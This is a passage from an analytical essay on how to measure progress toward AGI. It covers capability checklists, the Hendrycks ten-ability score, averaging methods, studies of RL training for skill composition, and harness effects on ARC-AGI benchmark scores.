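A capability that needs a new technique may still arrive soon, however. A table drawn up in early 2024 might well have put the training method behind reasoning models in the last column. About a year later, Aguirre gave scaling 95 per cent for the same ability. He also notes that companies are spending several times the cost of the Apollo programme on AI and employing thousands of highly paid specialists, and he advises against betting that they will fail. The calculation therefore undermines the claim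 that the parts already exist, but it doesn't show how soon somebody might invent the rest.

### How some of the rows have fared

Progress on the agency row has been much as Aguirre expected. He thought developers would turn language models into agents by adding "wrappers", or harnesses, and coding agents now work this way.

Truth-grounding has been less straightforward. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which models may decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 per cent. On the remaining questions, Gemini gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 58 per cent of the time. Gemini therefore got more questions right than Claude but also more wrong, about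 40 per cent of the total compared with about 33 per cent. A later article, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, similarly reports that GPT-5.5 led most objective benchmarks but was more likely than its competitors to give a wrong answer confidently. More capable models are evidently not always more truthful, but the gap between Claude and Gemini suggests that training choices make a large difference, which fits the 65 per cent Aguirre gives to known techniques.

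World models are the hardest of the listed capabilities to judge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models at unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In one common failure, a model worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the puzzle as a whole. Newer models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, so these failures don't show that world models need a new technique.

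There is less evidence about how well AI understands the physical world. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe a test in which models watch a short video and judge whether it is physically possible. The best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja, who also worked on Hendrycks's definition, and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to improve the results. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports early results from video generation systems that keep an updated three-dimensional map of a scene, which helps stop a dog's collar from vanishing or a love seat from turning into a couch. Others doubt that such additions will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* follows researchers who have left leading AI companies to look for alternatives,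 some because they think language models can never represent the world as people do. Aguirre's 30 per cent still seems a reasonable summary of that disagreement.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a list with a firmer basis than Aguirre's, whose rows he chose himself. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take the abilities on their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people large sets of mental tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal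 dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and define their ten abilities from the rest.

Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage, and 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
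| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a new pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add an item to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days of other activity | 0 | 0 |
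| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points within each ability follow detailed rules. Mathematics, for example, has five areas, and in each a model can earn one point for basic skill and another for proficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes name a benchmark and a pass mark, but they describe tasks instead of publishing a fixed exam. Evaluators can therefore use better tests as they appear, but two evaluators may reach different totals.

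The scores allow a small check on Aguirre's reply that abilities rise together. Seven of the ten rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found that AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of pre-training computation, but they decline to assume that a general factor works in AI as it does in people. They give every ability the same weight because on-the-spot reasoning predicts other abilities well in humans but may not in AI.

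Whether planning counts as a missing capability depends on what a test requires. GPT-5 gets full marks for planning, but it is worth only one point out of 100. A sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three European cities with limited direct flights and a friend to meet in Bucharest on certain days. Aguirre's planning row covers long-term plans with several levels, such as those for a building project or a research programme. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists that kind of planning first. GPT-5's full marks therefore don't show that the planning component a compositional model needs already exists.

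It can also be unclear which ability has failed. Khoja and Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions than when they saw the images, and with text they beat most people. A low score on the image version looks like poor reasoning, but the models can reason through the puzzles and the problem is probably their vision. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that most complex tasks draw on several abilities at once, and some of their tests combine them. Following a film, for instance, requires sight, hearing and working memory. Even so, good marks on ten sets of mostly short tests would be weak evidence that the abilities work together over a month-long project.

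### Memory and continual learning

Both models scored zero on only one of the ten abilities, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. Aguirre's row for learning and memory also includes working memory, but its main gap is the same. He notes that models learn during training and can use what is in their context window, but that existing techniques for continual learning had not been built into large general models.

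To test memory storage, an evaluator teaches the model something, such as an invented cipher, a short story or the hobbies of several fictional people. The model then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. Finally, the evaluator switches off external tools and asks about the material in a new session, where it is no longer in the context window.

Under those conditions, a zero follows almost directly from how companies deploy models. The weights stay fixed after training, and each new session starts with an empty context. Drexler counted fixed weights as a safety advantage, but they also prevent a model from learning from its work.

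Developers work around the lack of long-term memory mainly by putting long histories into the context window, or by storing documents in a database and having the harness retrieve relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and fail when a task involves days or weeks of accumulated information. Retrieval finds facts, but in their view it doesn't replace a memory that grows with experience. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

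In a compositional model, though, a workaround in the harness counts as a component if it works. A harness could save a phone number in a file and retrieve it a year later. Other items in the memory tests are harder to replace with notes. Suppose a user corrects the assistant's punctuation a few times without stating a rule. To apply the preference unprompted a week later, the system would have had to recognise that the corrections mattered and write them down in a useful form. Notes are an even poorer substitute for skill gained through practice, because a worker who improves over a year usually couldn't write down everything that has changed. On this reading, memory for facts meets the existence assumption in many jobs, but continual learning does not yet meet it.

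Whether a file of notes should count is partly a matter of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises Hendrycks and colleagues on this kind of point. Psychologists fixed the theory's broad structure, but whoever applies it to machines still has to choose the conditions for memory tests, the weights and how to add up the results. A company that sells a model with a harness could reasonably ask for a test of the whole product.

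Khoja and Hiscott sort the remaining gaps by the size of the advance each requires. "Business as usual" means steady engineering, a "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift is on the scale of the pre-trained networks behind modern language models. They expect business as usual to deal with vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination. They think only continual learning needs a breakthrough, probably a standard one. They quote Dario Amodei's suggestion that a model might update its weights while it processes a context. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which a small add-on module keeps adjusting the weights in response to experience.

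These proposals are close to present methods, which fits the 80 per cent that Aguirre gives to known techniques. But a standard breakthrough doesn't fit neatly into either of his last two columns. If someone combines familiar ideas in a way that works, observers will disagree about whether the technique is known or new. Aguirre's 15 per cent for new techniques and Khoja and Hiscott's talk of a breakthrough may therefore reflect much the same opinion. Neither account includes a demonstration that a large general model can learn from months of work without losing what it already knew.

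### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but their total score is a simple average of ten scores. They point out that a system could therefore score 90 per cent with no memory storage at all, describe such a system as suffering from amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the averaging is the real fault, because it allows strength in one ability to make up for the absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages. If $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores, then

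$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the extreme case $M_p$ equals the lowest score. Fourati averages $M_p$ over values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent, compared with 27 and 58 per cent on the ordinary average. (The current version of the definition puts GPT-5 at 57 per cent.) Imas, Koh and Legg's model of combined capabilities penalises the weakest skill for similar reasons.

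The objection is sound, but Fourati's figures depend heavily on a choice that has nothing to do with GPT-5's abilities. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 16 per cent. A thousandth would give it about 31 per cent, and a billionth about 8. The measure also penalises a single gap heavily. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get roughly 38 per cent, although it might be extremely useful in any job that doesn't need the tenth.

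Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent there, much closer to his measure's 24 than to 58. GPT-5.5 has since reached 85 per cent on the same benchmark, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, but Fourati's measure could not put it above 38 per cent if it would still score zero for memory storage, as its predecessors did. Progress on puzzles is different from progress on the weakest ability, and reading the ten scores is more informative than searching for the right average.

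The choice of abilities matters as much as the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human intelligence but gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A purely digital system could score no more than 50 per cent on that scale, even with perfect reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills to measure a mind apart from its body, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. For a compositional model the right weighting depends on the job, since a research assistant needs memory far more than rhythm and a warehouse robot needs to handle objects.

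### Gaps in the lists

Human intelligence tests also leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* includes reliability and data efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples), neither of which is among the ten abilities or Aguirre's 15. Psychologists had little reason to list them separately, since nearly everyone who takes their tests can already learn from modest experience. The Transformer article gives the example of driving, which its author learned in about 50 supervised hours. The forum post goes too far in claiming that language models have made no progress on any of its six problems. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, for example, reasoning models stayed accurate after a hundred turns, which is some progress in reliability. But the post does show that a list with a respectable scientific source can still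 fail the coverage assumption.

Nobody seems to have a complete list. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, another forum post, says that Hassabis himself seemed unsure what was missing. The post suggests forecasting each ability separately, which is roughly what Aguirre did. *a bad definition of agi* adds the vaguer complaint that people sense GPT-5 lacks something human that no existing definition captures. This objection is hard to test, but also hard to dismiss while the best available lists disagree about what to include.

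Passing a test may not prove that a model has the ability either. One sample question for visual memory asks who took credit for levitating Nessarose in the film *Wicked*. A model that has read a plot summary could answer without watching the film. Hendrycks and colleagues say that solving their examples does not settle whether a model can do the task, and they advise evaluators to change the wording and use similar but different questions. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy says that AGI evaluations, like IQ tests, are imperfect and open to criticism.

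### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later arguments have lacked an agreed measurement. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then relied on a different set of ten requirements, drawn up for a bet, several of which seemed closer to superintelligence. A published set of ten scores for Astra would have given both men a more definite basis for their arguments.

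Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to readers of the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model with no memory storage can't score above 90 per cent, and a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would still need more than half of the memory points to pass 95. Khoja's forecast therefore depends largely on progress in continual learning.

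## Training one model to combine skills it already has

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that were good at two skills separately made mistakes when they had to use both. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training can fix such failures. Their experiments bear on the integration assumption in its simplest setting, where one network contains all the parts.

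In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) treated each piece of text as drawing on a few random skills. They argued that as larger models get better at predicting text, they must also get better at combining skills, including in combinations that never occurred in their training text. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test in which an evaluator picks $k$ skills at random from a list of $N$ and asks a model for a text that uses all of them. The number of possible sets grows like $N^k$. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so a model must be combining most of them for the first time. But outsiders don't know what a commercial chatbot learned in training, so the test can't show how the chatbot came to combine skills. To study that, researchers need a task in which they control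 what the model has learned.

### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a task from 25 small functions, each of which changes a string of letters in a fixed way. A skill in their experiment is the ability to predict a function's output. Suppose that $g$ doubles every letter, and that $f$ alternates lower and upper case, starting with lower case. For the string "cat":

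- $f(\text{cat}) = \text{cAt}$
- $g(\text{cat}) = \text{ccaatt}$
- $f(g(\text{cat})) = f(\text{ccaatt}) = \text{cCaAtT}$
- $g(f(\text{cat})) = g(\text{cAt}) = \text{ccAAtt}$

The last two results differ. A model that knows both functions must also apply the inner one first and pass its result to the outer one.

The functions have names such as "func_16", so a model can't guess what they do, and its pre-training text can't have contained the answers. Yuan and colleagues taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, by rejection fine-tuning. They gave the model questions that included a function's definition and kept its correct answers. They then deleted the definition from the questions and trained the model to reproduce those answers, so it had to remember what the function does.

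After the model had learned all 25 functions separately, Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups. They used functions from one group in a second stage of training and combined functions from the other in the tests, so every test problem consisted of functions that the model knew but had never practised combining. They trained some copies of the model with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding a correct final string but giving no example of how to reason. They trained another copy with more rejection fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the test functions.

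| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Only RL on pairs of functions worked well, and it also helped with longer combinations than the model had practised. Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent. RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs gave similar results. RL on single functions alone raised accuracy on those functions to about 90 per cent but barely helped with combinations.

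The models' written reasoning on one problem shows what changed. The models had to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter and then alternate the case. The correct sequence is "htk", "hhttkk", "hHtTkK". A model trained only with rejection fine-tuning alternated the case of the original word and stopped. The model trained with RL on single functions removed the vowels and alternated the case but skipped the doubling. The model trained with RL on pairs reached the right answer after several unnecessary steps, including doubling the letters of the original word.

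On three-function problems in general, the models without RL on pairs mostly ignored the combination or misread its structure. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and it followed the right structure in about 83 per cent of its answers. 28 per cent of all answers were correct, and the other 55 per cent contained a mistake in applying an individual function. About a third of the answers with the right structure were therefore correct, which is consistent with the model applying each function correctly about 70 per cent of the time, since $0.7^3$ is 0.34. The model trained on single functions was correct about 90 per cent of the time when each function appeared alone. RL had largely taught the model how to combine functions, but it applied them less reliably in a chain, perhaps partly because later functions often receive longer strings.

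### Whether the result is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as a new skill if it combines existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before, and by that definition their model learned one through RL. Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model choose more often an answer it could already produce. They point out that the advantage of RL-trained models tends to shrink when every model gets many attempts at a problem and needs only one success. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with one or two functions, but with five, the gap between the model trained on combinations and its starting point grew from 4 percentage points on a single attempt to about 25 points over 1,024 attempts. A model that solved a problem once in a hundred tries would almost certainly solve it within 1,024, so the original model's chance on many of these problems must have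 been far lower.

A sceptic could still say that Llama could already combine functions before the experiment. Its pre-training presumably included a lot of code, where nested functions are common. The first stage of the experiment then trained it only on questions with one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs might have restored its earlier tendency to combine functions and extended it to new ones.

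In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reduced this uncertainty by controlling the pre-training as well. They pre-trained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with RL that rewarded only the correct final answer. After RL, the network solved problems that the pre-trained network rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off.

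Other experiments suggest that a model has to learn to combine skills before RL begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. When the supervised training included some two-part problems, RL on problems with three to five parts led to substantial gains. Without the two-part examples, the same RL led to no gains, although the model had all the separate skills. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* also traces the ability to the supervised stage, using a programming task with 119 basic operations and models of up to 32 billion weights.

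*Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A plausible explanation is that RL only works if the model can already combine skills to some extent, because RL can only reward correct answers that the model produces at least occasionally. Llama could have learned to combine steps by training on code, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' network could have learned to do so from its chains of rewrites. If so, RL can greatly extend the ability to combine skills but may not be able to create it.

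### Transfer to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice with strings would help a model with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic to make a target number from a given set of numbers. For example, a player can make 16 from 2, 3 and 5 with (3 + 5) × 2. The researchers taught the model the basic skills for both tasks, but gave it RL only on strings.

On Countdown problems with three numbers, the model solved about 17 per cent before RL, 20 per cent after RL on single string functions and 35 per cent after RL that included pairs of functions. Practice in combining string functions therefore helped with arithmetic much more than practice on single functions did. A model with the same string training that had never learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely. With four numbers, even the best model solved only about 6 per cent, so the transfer was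 limited.

Longer problems and new combinations are also different challenges. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated them by recording the structure of each Countdown solution. An expression such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) is balanced, because its two halves are equally complex. The expression 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)) is right-heavy, because the right side of each operation contains the next one. RL helped models solve problems with more numbers and with structures they had not seen in training, which is good evidence that they reused smaller solutions. But they learned balanced structures first and remained weak on right-heavy ones, even when the number of nested steps was the same. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to write the 2 before it has worked out the rest.

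### Three kinds of generalisation in OMEGA

The results were much worse on *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematical problems that Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated from 40 templates. They trained models on some kinds of problem and tested them on others, distinguishing three ways in which a new problem can differ from the training problems.

Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder case. For instance, a model that has practised counting rectangles inside an octagon must count them inside a 12-sided figure. Compositional generalisation combines methods the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires a different method, because the familiar one no longer works or takes far too long.

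One compositional test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, after separate training on common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials. The polynomials factor as follows:

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$

$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots. A model that found only the real roots of each polynomial would get 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and might answer that the polynomials have no common factor. To solve the problem, the model has to treat factors of polynomials as it treated factors of whole numbers in training, and neither set of training problems teaches this.

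A transformative test asks how many words of length $n$ someone can make from three letters, given $n-1$ copies of each. In training, a model learns to count such words case by case. For the test problem, it is much easier to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that would need $n$ copies of one letter.

Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems for each kind of generalisation. Both models showed the same pattern. The table gives typical and extreme results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points.

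| Test | Gain on familiar problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | 61 | 53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | 31 | 8 |
| Compositional, most pairs of skills | Often large | 6 or less |
| Compositional, best pair | Not comparable | 15 |
| Transformative, most problems | Often large | Near 0 |
| Transformative, rank of a matrix | 56 | −30 |

Even exploratory gains had limits. After training on easy and medium problems about common divisors, the model's accuracy on the hardest ones stayed at 3 per cent. In the matrix problems, the original model solved 70 per cent of the unfamiliar cases before RL and fewer afterwards, apparently because RL strengthened a method that didn't suit them. The model gained 10 points on one other transformative test, but only by using the old method on easy cases where it still worked.

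### Why both results can be right

The most obvious difference between the studies is what the training rewarded. Sun and colleagues never rewarded combining skills, because they wanted to know whether that ability would emerge from separate skills. Yuan and colleagues tested the same condition by using RL on single functions, and it failed for them too. The studies therefore agree where their designs overlap, as Yuan and colleagues point out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably improve the combined tasks.

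Skills practised separately do sometimes combine. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-weight model learned to write programs that simulated moving objects and boxes. It practised features such as rotation and gravity separately, and could then write programs that combined several of them. The paper's explanation is that programs can be combined structurally, by merging modules, whereas OMEGA's problems require a new line of reasoning. The same model's success rate stayed near zero on simulations that needed a qualitatively different approach.

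The string task is closer to the programming case because the expression $f(g(x))$ specifies which skills to use and in what order. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying two skills one after the other. Doing well at nested functions shows that a model can carry out a plan, but an OMEGA problem also requires it to find one. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) likewise found that success depends heavily on whether a model recognises a combination and matches its skills to the steps. That study gave models worked examples in the prompt instead of further training.

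The models also had different prior knowledge. Yuan and colleagues made sure that theirs had learned every function, but some of Sun and colleagues' models were weak at the separate skills. For example, RL raised accuracy on pattern matching from 6 per cent to only 22 per cent. If a combined problem requires pattern matching, a low score may be stronger evidence against the existence assumption than against integration. Weak skills can't explain every failure, since accuracy on many of the separate skills reached 69 per cent or more. The best OMEGA results came from pairs of closely related skills, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the gain.

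It is still unclear how best to prepare a model for RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared supervised training on separate skills with supervised training on combinations, each followed by RL on combinations. The model that started with combinations did slightly better on two-step problems, by 78 to 75 per cent, but the model that started with separate skills did better on five-step problems, by 67 to 47 per cent. This seems to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where RL failed without earlier examples of combination. The results may differ because of how well each model could already link steps.

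### Larger models and real mathematics

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides the best evidence that Yuan and colleagues' result extends beyond strings. It links ordinary mathematical problems so that the answer to one supplies a value for the next. The paper trains models on single problems or on linked pairs, then tests them on chains of three.

| Model size (billions of weights) | RL on single problems | RL including linked pairs |
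|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

On this kind of task, the 8-billion-weight model did better after practice on pairs than the 30-billion-weight model did without it. The improvement also extended to standard mathematical tests, which matters because solving artificially linked problems isn't useful in itself. But the problems are still chained in an explicit order, so the results don't show whether a model can find the connection between two methods, which is the harder question raised in OMEGA.

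### Integration as something to train

In these experiments, whether skills work together depends on training as well as on the skills themselves. A modest amount of practice on pairs of skills can make a large difference, so a failure to combine them today isn't good evidence of a permanent barrier. The integration assumption is best supported for chains of well-defined steps, when the model is already good at each step and has practised linking similar ones. It has much less support when somebody has to discover how the skills fit together.

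Training every combination separately would be impractical. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a real job may use hundreds of smaller skills in varying order. The argument for integration by training therefore depends on transfer, meaning that practice with some combinations improves the rest. Yuan and colleagues showed such transfer between functions and, to a lesser extent, from string tasks to Countdown. These experiments don't show that it extends from, say, mathematics to negotiating a contract.

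Small artificial tasks help establish causes because researchers can control which skills a model has and which combinations it has practised, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a large commercial model will fail. Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models in OMEGA are small by current standards, and developers train leading models on far more than 1,000 problems. OMEGA therefore can't show that RL on separate skills will never produce new combinations in larger models.

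Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real skills have less clear boundaries than the functions they used. Real tasks also rarely specify the order of the steps. For example, nobody tells the research assistant when to check whether a city has changed its counting method. A harness could impose some of the order, but only if its programmer knows it in advance.

The reward is also harder to supply. A computer can check a string or a number instantly, so RL can run through thousands of attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* recommends that developers train agents on whole sequences of steps with verifiable results, such as a series of database searches and calendar updates. A developer could reward the rent assistant for matching a table that an expert had checked. That would train it to combine search and calculation, but if the expert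 had missed the change in counting method, the assistant would be rewarded for missing it too.

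## Systems built around a model on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Developers can also combine capabilities outside the network, by building a harness around a model that they can't retrain. In 2026 such harnesses raised scores on some of the hardest AI tests by 20 points or more, but newer models with simpler harnesses often caught up within weeks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, the ARC Prize Foundation, predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind the API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model. Its example is chain of thought, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 with a harness and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. If developers regularly build into models what harnesses once supplied, a description of today's harness may help predict what the next systems can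 do but not how they are built.

### What Astra could remember

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It publishes 25 games, holds back 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition.

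The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions that a typical successful person needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels have more weight.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the same model on the semi-private games with two harnesses.

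| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

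In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Neither feature includes advice about the games. Even so, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

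OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so these settings mostly removed a handicap that the harness had imposed.

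Much of Astra's deficit in the Standard harness also seems to come from games it never finished. The public and semi-private sets contain 80 games, or 480 combinations of game and effort setting, and Astra solved the game in both harnesses in only 167 of them. Its Adapter runs were nearly perfect at every setting on the semi-private games, so the Standard runs must account for most of the failures.

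ARC Prize nevertheless treats the Standard score as the figure for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to manage its own memory. It also has good reason to be wary of harnesses, since a harness can contain its designer's understanding of particular puzzles, which may be useless on others. In an early test, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it.

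François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark from general settings that any API customer can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts the general settings if testers report them along with the cost, although they make companies harder to compare. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who didn't have to forget their thoughts after each move. Many reports mistakenly mix the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

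### Land's 29 attempts at each puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is an older, non-interactive test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver gets two guesses at what the same rule does to a new grid. Johan Land (2026), an independent researcher, describes his harness for it in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*.

The harness collects up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle. Eight treat the grids as text, ten treat them as slightly distorted pictures, and eleven write a program that transforms one grid into the other. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. If the early attempts agree, the harness skips the rest to save money. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and gives two points to its first choice and one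 point to its second. The two answers with the most points become the final guesses.

The different formats help. In one puzzle, the rule was to enlarge a small region as if under a lens. Seven of the ten picture attempts got it right, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. Another puzzle required tracing a boundary, and only programs solved it.

In early February 2026, ARC Prize announced that Land's system had officially scored 72.9 per cent at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. The harness added 20 percentage points to the score and made each puzzle about 20 times as expensive.

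In Land's own run on the public puzzles, at least one attempt was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system got 128 right. The judges solved seven more than a simple majority vote would have. For one of these, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges chose the only correct attempt. In another puzzle, where water flowed downwards, the test grid added walls, and the judges wrongly rejected the few attempts that had taken them into account. Separate attempts at the hardest ARC puzzles often make the same mistakes, which was rare in Meyerson and colleagues' voting experiment.

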